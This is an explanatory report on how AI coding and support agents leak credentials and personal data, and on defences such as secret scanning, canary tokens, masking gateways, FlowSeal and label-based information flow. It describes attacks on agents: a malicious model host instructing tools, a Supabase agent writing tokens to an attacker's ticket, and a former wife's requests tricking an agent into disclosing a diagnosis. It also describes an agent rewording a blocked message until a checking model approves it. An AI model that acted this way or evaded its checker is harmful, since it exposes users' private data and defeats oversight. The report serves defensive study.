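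The file has also spread beyond GitHub. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports finding it in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained the file, and that 33 of those files held live credentials. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged software. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and deleting the file from the original project would not remove the token from any of them.

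### Anthropic's response

Anthropic issued no formal statement, according to Xataka's *Pulsar "Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar" en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*, but Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News. He said that Claude Code had historically not removed secrets and that his team was looking into prevention. The team planned to try a basic secret scanner and a check in auto mode, which spares developers from maintaining lists of permitted commands, but neither had a release date. Cherny recommended auto mode over permission rules, but agreed ("Yeah good catch") when a reader pointed out that it could expose secrets in the same way.

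Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it. That doesn't follow, since the instruction stays on one computer and the file can reach GitHub from another. GitGuardian also examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes, which counts against his argument. He is right that the file doesn't belong in a shared repository, but users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

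Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that it comes from Claude Code itself. A better model might put fewer passwords in its commands, but Claude Code would still save any that appeared there.

The problem seems to have been shrinking before Apiiro published. GitGuardian's monthly count of leaked credentials peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October. GitGuardian says it doesn't know what changed and that Anthropic would have to answer that.

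### Why scanners miss a typed password

Secret scanners mostly look for the formats of known keys. Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, and most keys are long random strings, which rarely occur in ordinary text. Passwords that people choose have neither feature. Apiiro gives the example of a PostgreSQL password typed after "PGPASSWORD=", which a scanner looking for key formats can't distinguish from an ordinary word in a command.

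Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 files in which it had found secrets.

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Gitleaks | 564 |
| Flagged by TruffleHog | 643 |
| Flagged by both | 300 |
| Missed by both | 215 |

The third figure follows from the others. Each program found little more than half of the files, and running both would still have missed 19%. The true share missed may be higher, because the test leaves out any file whose secrets Apiiro missed. A flagged file may also have contained a second password that the scanner overlooked.

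Developers could add a rule for anything that follows "PGPASSWORD=", but it would also flag harmless placeholders and miss passwords passed in the many other ways programs accept them. Scanning works better when the software already has the exact secret to search for. Sim's software supplies a workflow's credentials, so it can search for those values wherever data leaves the system and replace each one with its variable's name. An operator can then see which key a failed request used without seeing the key's value.

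Sim acknowledges several limits. It doesn't replace values shorter than eight characters, because short strings occur too often in normal text. It can't recognise a secret after a program has re-encoded it, and a few lines of code could print a key one character at a time without producing a match. It would also miss the payment key in the shop's staff note, which reaches Sim as ordinary text, unless the same workflow had used that key.

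### Changing how agents get secrets

An organisation can stop the settings file from reaching a repository. GitLab lets administrators reject uploads by file name, but the rule checks only newly added files, so somebody has to remove existing copies first. Deleting a file doesn't remove it from the project's history. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a test repository, including one deleted in the next commit, and gave the repository to an agent built on the same attack framework as in Microsoft's case. The agent found eight of the nine, including the deleted one. Because deleted credentials can still be found, Apiiro tells developers to rotate every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up.

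Keeping each secret in its own file would have helped in the NordLayer case, because the assistant would have read one token instead of a collection of production passwords. It would still have sent that token to the AI service ten times, and separate files wouldn't have protected the environment variables it listed later.

References keep the secret's value out of the model's context. If the model writes a variable's name in a command, the saved approval contains only the name. Apiiro recommends this, but the agent can still print the variable. Prismor's *TrapDoor* describes a stricter version for Claude Code, in which the model sees only placeholders. A small program on the developer's computer substitutes the real value just before the command runs and removes it from the output. Prismor reports no leaks in its tests, but these used the program as intended, and a command that transformed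 the secret before printing it would presumably get past the filter.

Apiiro also recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps passwords out of the saved rules but may allow far more than the developer intended. A pattern that allows every request made with curl, a common program for web requests, would let the agent send data to any address without asking again.

If the ten NordLayer sessions had used short-lived tokens, like those in Hartman's broker design, any copy left in their logs would have been useless. Such tokens do little against an attacker who can act within minutes, as the agent in Microsoft's case did.

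Companies can also plant fake keys, which give no access but alert their owner when somebody tries them. They can reveal a thief who copies a whole configuration file and tests its contents, and researchers have used them to check what happens to secrets sent to model hosts. But a fake key gives no warning if somebody reads it without trying it. In GitGuardian's test, the model declined to use the credentials it had found, so a fake among them would have raised no alarm. A fake production password would probably have raised no alarm in NordLayer's case either, because the assistant only needed the GitLab token.

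## Copies held by model hosts: the Dragos canary experiment

The coding assistant in NordLayer's first case was working as designed when it sent a file of production passwords to an outside AI service ten times. Inference, the computation that produces a model's next output, often runs on another company's machines, and the context may pass through other companies on the way.

### The route of a prompt

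In the simplest arrangement, an application sends its requests straight to the company that made the model. But many models run on the machines of model hosts, or inference providers, which often had no part in making the models. Developers commonly reach these hosts through a router such as OpenRouter, which accepts requests through one interface and passes each to a host. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that the hosts determine whether anyone logs a prompt and who can read it.

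A host may forward the request to another host, and some marketplaces let resellers sell access to models that run elsewhere. A prompt could therefore pass through a router, a reseller, a host and a second host, all of them outside companies. Encryption protects the prompt between companies, but each one normally has to decrypt it to forward it or run a model on it.

Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a fake model service on the internet. Scanners found it, and directories of "free" AI services listed it under the names of popular models. A real coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history, a list of files, the paths of its working folders and a full list of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. The researcher did nothing with the session, but the operator of such a service writes the replies and could tell the agent to run one of those tools. ThreatCluster's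 *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises an earlier test in which some routers inserted harmful commands into replies and others used planted cloud keys. The summary's counts are inconsistent, so it is better evidence that such attacks happen than of how often they do.

Routers can also spread one conversation over several hosts. The shop's agent sent the model nineteen requests that each contained the entire refund row, so one request to a compromised host would be enough to expose it. Suppose a router picked one of ten hosts at random for each request, and attackers had broken into one of the ten. The chance that at least one of the nineteen requests went to that host would be 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If the router kept the whole conversation on one randomly chosen host, the chance would be 10%.

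### A fake key in every prompt

HD Moore, who created the hacking tool Metasploit and is now chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts on these routes. His team used canary tokens, which are bait like the fake keys that companies plant to catch thieves. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the team had put the tokens into two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

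The team sent the prompts between July and November. Each contained a one-time web link, a fake login and a working key to an empty AWS account, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. The bait also included links to private code repositories, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises Ars Technica's report. Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, so that if somebody tried a key, he could look up the prompt, model and route it came from.

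A route can include several companies, though, and a used key doesn't show which of them lost it. Moore therefore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to somebody using the secrets. The team also studied error messages in which one company's error was wrapped inside another's, and watched which systems fetched images from the prompts. They mapped roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they couldn't identify. A customer who had checked the privacy policy of every company they knew about might still have missed a company on the route.

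### Keys stolen on the way in

Attackers had copied requests from at least three hosts. In the worst case, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that they tried some of the keys within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Two hundred keys is one for every ten thousand prompts, but the rate on the hosts they had broken into must have been higher, because the attackers could copy only what passed through those hosts.

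The attackers looked in AWS's file storage and in two services where companies keep other passwords and keys. They tried to switch on AI models, which would have billed the account's owner for the computing, and they added their own users to keep access.

Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model because the host had rejected the requests first, so a more careful model would not have prevented their theft. Moore infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the host's systems.

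None of the three hosts knew about the breach until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which had travelled alongside the bait. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July, so some customers may have been exposed for months.

On one marketplace, several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with the ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything. Moore concluded that certain intermediaries had logged prompts and passed data to people who later used the planted credentials. Under30CEO notes that some marketplaces give traffic to the lowest bidder. That favours resellers who make money from the prompts, because they can charge less for the model.

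### Promises not to keep the prompt

Customers with sensitive data can often choose zero data retention (ZDR), under which a host doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. Moore recorded visits to the planted links from a Chinese AI laboratory's systems. Between July and October, more than half of the requests sent to the laboratory's models led to such a visit. Among requests marked for ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, so there is no sign that the settings helped. Requests sent through some American hosts that resold the same models also led to these visits.

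A visit to a link doesn't by itself prove that anyone stored the prompt, since software could open the link while processing the request. Dragos had stronger evidence of storage in other cases. Some links received visits months after the only request that contained them, and one link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. Somebody must have kept at least the links, though those prompts may not have been marked for zero data retention (ZDR).

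A host can also keep copies without breaking any promise. Cybernews reports that AI providers commonly store prompts for training, safety, abuse monitoring or business reasons, sometimes indefinitely. If the shop never asked for ZDR, its host's published policy may allow the host to keep the refund row.

### What unused bait leaves unknown

The experiment covered particular hosts and routes over five months, so it doesn't show that every provider discloses prompts or give a rate for the industry. The count of three is a minimum because a key raises an alarm only if somebody copies the prompt, notices the key and tries it. A host that stored every prompt for years without looking at them would raise no alarm, and neither would a thief who wanted customer lists and ignored keys.

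The bait was also unusually attractive. Software can easily find an AWS key, and a thief can make money from it within minutes. A stolen home address has to be sold or used in a fraud, and its owner has no log that records the attempt. Moore's method can therefore catch people who steal credentials much more reliably than people who steal personal data, although both kinds of data travel in the same request.

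Dragos sells security products, but the findings don't rest only on its word. Several hosts have since described failures of their own.

### OpenRouter and the hosts respond

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three hosts and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the entry points that hosts offer for particular models, some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

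OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to run such tests continuously, and it is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints will need "appropriate assurances and validation" to regain ZDR eligibility. Regular tests should catch some careless or dishonest hosts, but a host that quietly stores prompts could pass, so OpenRouter would still have to rely on that host's word or inspect its systems.

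As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the hosts it removed. Network Security Magazine reports that Dragos hasn't named them either. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. If they are wrong, the mistake may have arisen because OpenRouter linked to incident statements from those three hosts. According to ENTER.CO, the three hosts described different failures.

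| Host | Its account of what happened | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was processing requests for a DeepSeek model and obtained application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
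| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily while it completed security tests, after an incident involving a third party.

杨 (2026), in *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格*, describes ZDR as a host's promise not to store prompts or responses. If Together AI had made and kept that promise for those requests, the outsider would have had no samples to download. The promise would have done little for Phala's customers, because the attacker was on the server while it was handling their requests. Even if Novita had deleted every prompt immediately, MiniMax would still have received a copy. Some customers' data went to MiniMax, a company they hadn't chosen, for over five months without any attack.

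According to Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential that gave access to prompts, and those prompts may have contained other people's credentials. All four hosts advise customers who may be affected to replace any secret that was in a prompt.

### Fewer companies on the route

Moore advises organisations to run models on their own infrastructure where they can, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider instead of using a router's standard pool of hosts or its resellers. The choice determines how many companies receive the shop's refund row.

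| Arrangement | Outside companies that receive the row |
|---|---|
| Reseller marketplace | The marketplace, the reseller, the host and anyone the host forwards to |
| Router with its standard pool | The router, every host it picks and anyone they forward to |
| Router with one chosen host | The router, that host and anyone it forwards to |
| Direct contract with a provider | That provider and anyone it forwards to |
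| Model on the shop's own machines | None for inference |

Choosing the host is easy, since the shop can keep its router and change a setting. The shop loses the convenience of switching hosts when one is slow or expensive. It also still depends on the host's own routing, so a customer who had chosen Novita for a MiniMax model could still have had requests forwarded.

With a direct contract, the shop has one privacy policy to read and one company to hold responsible. This is probably the best option for most small companies, but the provider still receives a copy of every field in the row, and attackers can break into large providers too. Whichever route the shop uses, it can test that route as Moore did, by planting fake keys in its agent's context. Thinkst, a security company, offers such keys for free.

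Self-hosting takes the outside company off the route, but it limits the shop to models that their makers let others download, which excludes the leading commercial ones. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (2026), Jaushin Lee of the security vendor Zentera Systems calls self-hosting "a false comfort" for anyone who thinks it solves the security problem, because it leaves the organisation's own staff to do all the work of protecting the system. This is a fair concern, since a shop with two developers may well guard a model server less carefully than a large provider would.

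The software around a self-hosted model also needs protection. Microsoft (2026) describes a compromise of the LiteLLM gateway. A company that hosts its own model may also run such a gateway, and prompts pass through it on their way from the applications to the model. Self-hosting also has no effect on what the agent does with the data it receives. It wouldn't have stopped the Supabase attack, in which the agent wrote the tokens onto the attacker's ticket, or kept the screenshots out of public repositories.

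### Taking data out before the call

If the shop needs an outside host, it can send that host less. Network Security Magazine recommends removing anything in a known key format before a request leaves the organisation. Under30CEO also suggests turning on the secret filters that some providers offer, but these work only after a request arrives. If attackers are copying requests at the host's entrance, as Moore believes they were, they may get the secret before the filter removes it.

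Such a filter recognises keys by their format, as secret scanners do, so it might well catch the payment key in the shop's staff note. The customer's name, postal address and date of birth would not match, so they would still go to the host. Filters for personal data can look for other formats, such as those of phone numbers and email addresses, but format is a poor guide to sensitivity. The refund row contains the refund date and the customer's date of birth, which may be written in the same format and distinguished only by their column names. If a staff member has copied the date of birth into a note, there is no column name to identify it.

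Sensitive free text is even harder to detect. Suppose the staff note also asks colleagues not to phone the customer at home because her husband doesn't know about the purchase. That sentence contains no name, number or key for a pattern to match, but the customer might mind it being disclosed more than her phone number. Unreleased product plans and doctors' descriptions of symptoms are hard to detect for the same reason.

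Removal also works only for data the model doesn't need. The model can answer a question about a refund date without seeing the customer's postal address. But if she asks whether the shop has her correct address, a model that has to compare the address on file with the one she gives must see both, and the company running the model receives them too.

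## Checking content on the way in and out: masking gateways and FlowSeal

Masking means removing or replacing sensitive values before passing data on. The shop could do this with a gateway, a program between the database and the agent that reads every response. A proxy broker already sits there, and some vendors sell one product that does both jobs. hoop.dev's *Credential Leakage for Tool-Using Agents* describes one that holds the database credential, hides fields according to the customer's rules and records each session. The post contains no measurements. It advises customers to write rules for fields that hold secrets, "such as password columns or API keys". Such rules would miss the shop's payment key, because an employee pasted it into a column for staff notes.

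### What each method removes from the refund row

Leaving columns out of the query is the most reliable method because it doesn't depend on detecting sensitive data. A gateway can get a similar result by hiding listed columns, as long as someone has listed the right ones.

The other methods examine the values. Pattern matching removes text in a known format, such as an email address, but can't tell the customer's date of birth from the refund date. An entity recogniser is a model trained to label words as names, places or organisations, so it can find values with no fixed format. The methods should give roughly these results on the refund row.

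| Method | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Select one column | Eleven fields, including the staff note and its key | The refund date |
| Hide listed columns | Every column on the list | The key, unless the list includes staff notes |
| Match patterns | Email address, phone number, and the key if its format is known | Name, postal address, card digits, the rest of the note |
| Recognise entities | Name, and perhaps the postal address | Card digits, the key, most of the note |

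Many gateway products combine patterns and recognisers, but even together these would miss the staff note's request not to phone the customer at home.

### How much the detectors miss

Detectors do best on identifiers with rigid formats, but products differ even on those. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 scanned documents that people had annotated. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, flagged 97% of the documents containing a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's cloud service 70%. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive information the researchers recorded had no detector in any of the four products.

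Names and addresses are harder. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model used as a detector missed 22.3% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while the recogniser spaCy found 95.1% of them. Every detector in the test did badly on locations, so a gateway may miss the customer's postal address. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio caught only 7% of the most sensitive items in its benchmark, against 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also caught only 2% of partial mentions, presumably including the last four digits of a card. Language models seem better at this, but a shop that sends its rows to an outside model for masking gives another company the data it wanted to hide.

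Entity recognisers would not help with the payment key. *PIIBench* (2026) reports that recognisers trained on general or financial text scored zero on passwords, usernames and API keys. The shop would therefore depend on pattern matching, which misses keys in unexpected places. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a computer. One program's command line contained a cloud key as a fallback value, inside shell punctuation that scanners looking for "api_key=" would not match. Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 simulated sessions. A filter that replaced recognised secrets with placeholders still leaked 23.5% of them. These were the 200 credentials that had been split into pieces, and no others leaked.

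### Stand-ins that software swaps back

A gateway can replace values instead of deleting them. Suppose it changes the customer's name to CUSTOMER_1 and keeps a table on the shop's own machine linking the two. The model writes "Dear CUSTOMER_1", and the gateway restores the name before the reply goes out. The version that *PromptGraph* (2026) describes restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes further checks. If the model rewrites a placeholder, the software does not restore the name, so a customer might get a letter addressed to "Customer One".

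*SurrogateShield* (2026) uses realistic false values instead, such as another plausible name, so the model has more natural text to work with. The paper says that no real personal data reaches the model's provider. But its detector scores 98.87%, and any value it misses is sent unchanged.

Stand-ins also let the model answer the customer who asks whether the shop has her correct address, without seeing either the address on file or the one she typed. The gateway can give the two addresses the same stand-in if they match and different ones if they don't. If she writes "Rd" where the database has "Road", the gateway has to standardise the addresses before comparing them.

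Crude replacement can ruin an agent's work. Xia and Park gave four models 200 simulated tasks that depended heavily on file paths and recorded how many the models completed.

| Masking method | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| One generic label | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
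| SlotGuard | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% | 89.5% |

Their program, SlotGuard, hides the private part of a path but keeps its shape and file type, and it replaces a key with a fake one in the same format. An agent that sees only a generic label can't say which file to open. Generic labels would probably do much less harm to agents that answer questions. On the prompts in *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), generic redaction scored 0.93 for answer consistency, against 0.96 for the paper's own method, and six of the seven methods in the paper completed every task.

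*RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's support assistant that draws on old tickets. After the developers masked the tickets, the assistant stopped copying previous people's details into new replies, and its answers improved. But the masking program also mistook two common Romanian words for usernames and removed them everywhere for eleven days before anyone noticed, damaging about 3,000 passages.

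Stand-ins protect data from the company that runs the model, but they offer little protection against a misdirected tool call, because the software restores the real value when the tool needs it. If a fraudster persuades the agent to email CUSTOMER_1's phone number to a stranger, the gateway may fill in the real number. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop theft by prompt injection. The shop would also have to check where the data is going.

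### Scanning every way out

Filtering the agent's final reply is too late, because by then the agent may have emailed the courier, saved the phone number to memory and left a copy of the row in the logs. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* therefore recommends one filter for replies to users, messages to other agents, memory writes and audit logs. It suggests masking most sensitive data but blocking output that contains passwords or private keys. Amazon's own memory service filters personal data from long-term memories by default, but its short-term memory keeps the original text.

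AWS also recommends recording each filtering decision with the type of data and its destination, because a sudden rise in detections may be a sign of prompt injection. But it warns that a filter that masks too much will drive people to work around it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested filtering only the final reply. In a set of tasks without an attacker, the filter cut the leak rate in those replies from 48% to 1%, but the rate for internal messages and shared memory stayed at 31%. In a smaller test, agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, while their final replies leaked almost nothing.

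The researchers then built a filter for the internal channels and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Each scenario came with a list of its sensitive fields and the fields each channel needed, which the shop's filter would not have. A filter that has to work this out for itself would probably do worse. The tests also used models from 2024.

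Logs need a different treatment because engineers use them to repair faults. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, simulated data workflows with deliberate errors, such as returning the wrong customer's records. They masked the logs in various ways, then tested whether, from the masked logs, one program could repair the fault and another could identify the customer.

| Log | Faulty runs with correct output after repair | Runs in which the log identified the customer |
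|---|---|---|
| Masked by patterns | 140 of 210 | 225 of 240 |
| Sensitive fields deleted | 140 of 210 | 221 of 240 |
| Consistent stand-ins | 210 of 210 | 0 of 240 |

The first two methods removed the evidence that the records belonged to the wrong customer, but left her email address in an encoded form that the second program could decode. The stand-ins preserved the comparison, as in the address example. Xu and colleagues wrote the rules for the stand-ins to fit the identifiers in their own test, so the result of zero may not hold for other systems. Even with stand-ins, the logs showed how many rows each request had selected. An attacker who knew each customer's row count could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. Removing certain counters from one version of the log stopped this.

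### Disclosing a diagnosis without repeating it

A filter that looks for names and numbers can't catch a leak that contains neither. El Yagoubi and colleagues classed 82% of the leaks they analysed as paraphrases, such as "Patient is being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnosis code. Their counts add up to only 226 leaks, so the exact share is uncertain. In a separate test of detection methods, searching for planted markers found 8% of leaks, adding patterns for formatted identifiers raised this to 18%, and a language model that judged the meaning found 93%.

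An agent can also disclose a fact by leaving text in place. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental-health records. Mark's former wife, Emily, wants to know his diagnosis. She creates a shared page that mixes true and false statements about his health and asks the agent to tidy it by deleting whatever doesn't match its records. The agent deletes the false statements and leaves the true ones, all of which Emily wrote.

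In a second attack, Emily asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared page of professional notes. In a third, she emails the agent and asks it to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks for the full details. None of the three attacks uses prompt injection in the usual sense, because Emily only makes requests.

Many defences instruct the model to get the owner's consent before it answers a request for private information. These attacks work because the model doesn't recognise them as requests for private information. In one published trace, the agent decided that the shared page was "internal coordination" and that its consent procedure didn't apply.

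### FlowSeal's interceptor

In FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues' defence, ordinary code between the agent and its tools triggers the checks, so the model can't skip them. Before the agent starts, somebody registers each sensitive record's text, its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can fill in some of this from existing data, such as an email's sender or a document's permissions.

When the agent reads something, the interceptor runs the call, scans the result for registered records and adds any it finds to a list. It then passes the result on unmasked, so the model and the company running it receive the records in full.

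When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor extracts the text and the destination from the call. It lets the call through if the destination is trusted and refuses it if the destination is listed as untrusted. It treats every other destination as unknown and looks up which listed records that recipient may not receive. If there are none, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, a separate model receives those records and the proposed text and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. In the tests, the list of records included every registered record from the start, so the separate model also compared the text with records the agent hadn't yet read.

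This is the information-flow rule from the classical form, with one exception added. An agent may write content *c* to destination *d* only if

class(*c*) ≤ class(*d*), or check(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

After the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes gets a higher confidentiality class than any unknown recipient has. The first condition then fails for every unknown recipient, and the checking model decides whether to allow an exception to the confidentiality label. Approving one is a form of declassification.

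For the shared page of professional notes, the agent drafted an entry based on Mark's diagnoses. The interceptor identified Emily as an unknown recipient, and the checker returned BLOCKED. The agent then wrote that it was supporting its client "through standard wellness protocols", and the checker passed this version. FlowSeal also gives the agent a tool for asking the record's owner for permission.

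### FlowSeal against five other defences

The main benchmark, SPR, simulates office and messaging applications. Shim and colleagues ran each attack three times on each of 105 scenarios and counted the share of sensitive items that leaked. They compared FlowSeal with three SPR prompts of increasing strictness, a prompt from the PrivacyLens benchmark, and FAN, which uses a model to screen outgoing messages. They also gave the agents harmless requests in the same settings to see how useful each agent remained.

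| Defence | Shared notes | Clean-up | Two channels | Harmless requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR prompt 1 | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| SPR prompt 2 | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| SPR prompt 3 | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| PrivacyLens prompt | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| FAN | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The paper's headline comparison is with the second SPR prompt, which makes FlowSeal's advantage look larger than a comparison with the simplest SPR prompt would. The simplest prompt leaked less than the second and fulfilled more requests. FlowSeal still leaked far less than the simplest prompt and scored only 3.5 points lower on usefulness. (The text gives the two-channel rate for the second prompt as 38.5%, but the results table gives 43.8%.) FlowSeal leaked 0.5% of items on scenarios adapted from PrivacyLens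 and 3.3% on scenarios adapted from ConVerse, a benchmark of conversations between agents.

The harmless requests never required the agent to share anything sensitive, so the 72.4% doesn't measure whether it still shares data when it should. Shim and colleagues ran another test in which sharing was the right outcome and the owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal's agent disclosed the records in only 32.7% of cases, against 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences in that test. It often didn't ask for permission. In the shop, a courier might never get an address that the customer was happy to share.

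The additional checks raised the cost of a run from $0.092 to $0.109 and made it take 37% longer. On the shared-notes attack, leaks stayed below 2% whether the agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How a checking model goes wrong

The paper includes a proof that no protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. Its conclusion omits that condition and refers to "formally guaranteeing" the result. But the checker is a language model, and most of the protection depends on its answers. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always allowed the message, FlowSeal leaked 24.9% of items in the shared-notes attack.

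They report that the checker can miss a sensitive value buried in a long sentence, and that it sometimes blocks a harmless message for mentioning a record by name. It can also be inconsistent. In one trace, the agent wrote a vague version of Mark's details and asked the checker whether it was safe, and the checker approved it. When the agent tried to post the text, the same kind of check blocked it. The block was correct, but an agent that keeps rewording a blocked message gives the checker more chances to approve it wrongly.

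Outsiders can get some checking models to approve a leak. The researchers used real Gmail and Notion accounts to test PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence that asks a model to judge whether each disclosure is appropriate. The attacker's page carried headings that described the clean-up as treatment coordination under American health-privacy law. PrivacyChecker adopted that description and approved the disclosure, and 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked. FlowSeal leaked none, but the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases.

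FlowSeal's checker is harder to manipulate because it never sees the attacker's page or the conversation. It does see the text the agent is about to send, so an attacker might be able to manipulate it through a passage that the agent copied into that text. Shim and colleagues didn't test this because they exclude prompt injection from their study.

The checker also checks only for registered records. In one ConVerse conversation, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered, and FlowSeal let it through. The shop could easily fail to register the payment key in its staff note, because nobody remembers it's there. It could register every staff note, but it would have to name itself as the owner. If it named the customer, FlowSeal would treat her as a trusted recipient, and a reply containing the key would reach her unchecked.

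The interceptor has similar gaps. In the published pseudocode, it runs any tool that nobody has classified as reading, writing or sharing. So a tool that loads images could send data out unchecked, unless the shop had classified it as a way of sending data. The pseudocode also checks whether a recipient is trusted before it looks at particular records. If the pseudocode is followed literally, a recipient Mark had approved for one record could receive all of them, although the paper's text says approval covers only the records requested.

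Shim and colleagues point out that an attacker could also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. One message might say that a customer's parcel contains a gift, and another that it must not arrive before her husband leaves for work. Blocking every message to an unknown recipient after the agent has read a protected record would stop this without interpreting the text. Shim and colleagues tried the equivalent by making the checker always answer BLOCKED, and the agent fulfilled none of the harmless requests.

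## Labelling what tools return: FIDES and CaMeL

FlowSeal relies on a model to judge whether a message is safe to send. An older method uses a fixed rule instead. Software labels each piece of data and, before the data moves, compares that label with the destination's. FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, are 2025 designs that apply this method to agents.

### Labels with an order

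In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a mathematical model of secrecy for the US Air Force. Its two main rules are that a user may read only documents at or below their clearance, and that a program working with documents at one level may not write to a lower level. The first rule is ordinary access control, but the second restricts what a program can do after it has read something. If an officer's program has opened a secret file, it can't write to an unclassified one, even though the officer may use both, because it might copy secret information into it.

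In 1976 Dorothy Denning generalised this from military ranks to any set of labels that forms a lattice. The labels have an order, in which *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as strict as *a*. Some pairs have no order between them, since "payroll" is neither stricter nor looser than "medical". But every pair has a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the loosest label that is at least as strict as both. Data may still flow only to a destination whose label is at least as strict, as with the refund row and the search engine. The join adds a rule for combined data:

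label(*x* combined with *y*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

How labels combine matters for agents because they mix data all the time. A summary of payroll and medical records gets a stricter label than either source had, and it can go only to places allowed to hold both kinds of data.

### The refund row with reader sets

One convenient kind of label is a list of the parties who may read the data. A shorter list is stricter, so the join of two lists is their intersection. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text that draws on both. Writing *L*(*x*) for the permitted readers of *x*, and *R* for everyone who can read a channel such as an email or a group chat, the rules become

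*L*(*x* combined with *y*) = *L*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*y*)

*x* may go into the channel only if *R* ⊆ *L*(*x*)

Suppose the shop labels three of the fields in the refund row like this.

| Field | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Refund date | Support staff, customer |
| Postal address | Support staff, customer, courier |
| Staff note | Support staff |

In this example, anyone may read the customer's question. When the agent runs its lookup, the whole row enters its context, and the context's label becomes the intersection of the three lists, which is {support staff}.

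The agent now tries to email the courier, who isn't in {support staff}, so the software blocks the email. It would also block an email to a fraudster, even if he had persuaded the model to send it. The check doesn't depend on the email's wording, so the software blocks a paraphrase of the staff note as well as a copy.

The same rule blocks the agent's reply to the customer, because she isn't in {support staff} either. The reply might contain only the refund date, but the model wrote it after reading the staff note, and the software can't determine whether the note influenced it. Because the tool returned surplus fields, the agent can't send the customer her answer.

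If the query had returned only the refund date, the context's label would be {support staff, customer}. The reply would go through, but an email to the courier would still fail. The other solution is to keep the fields separate so that each has its own label.

### Variables the planner cannot read

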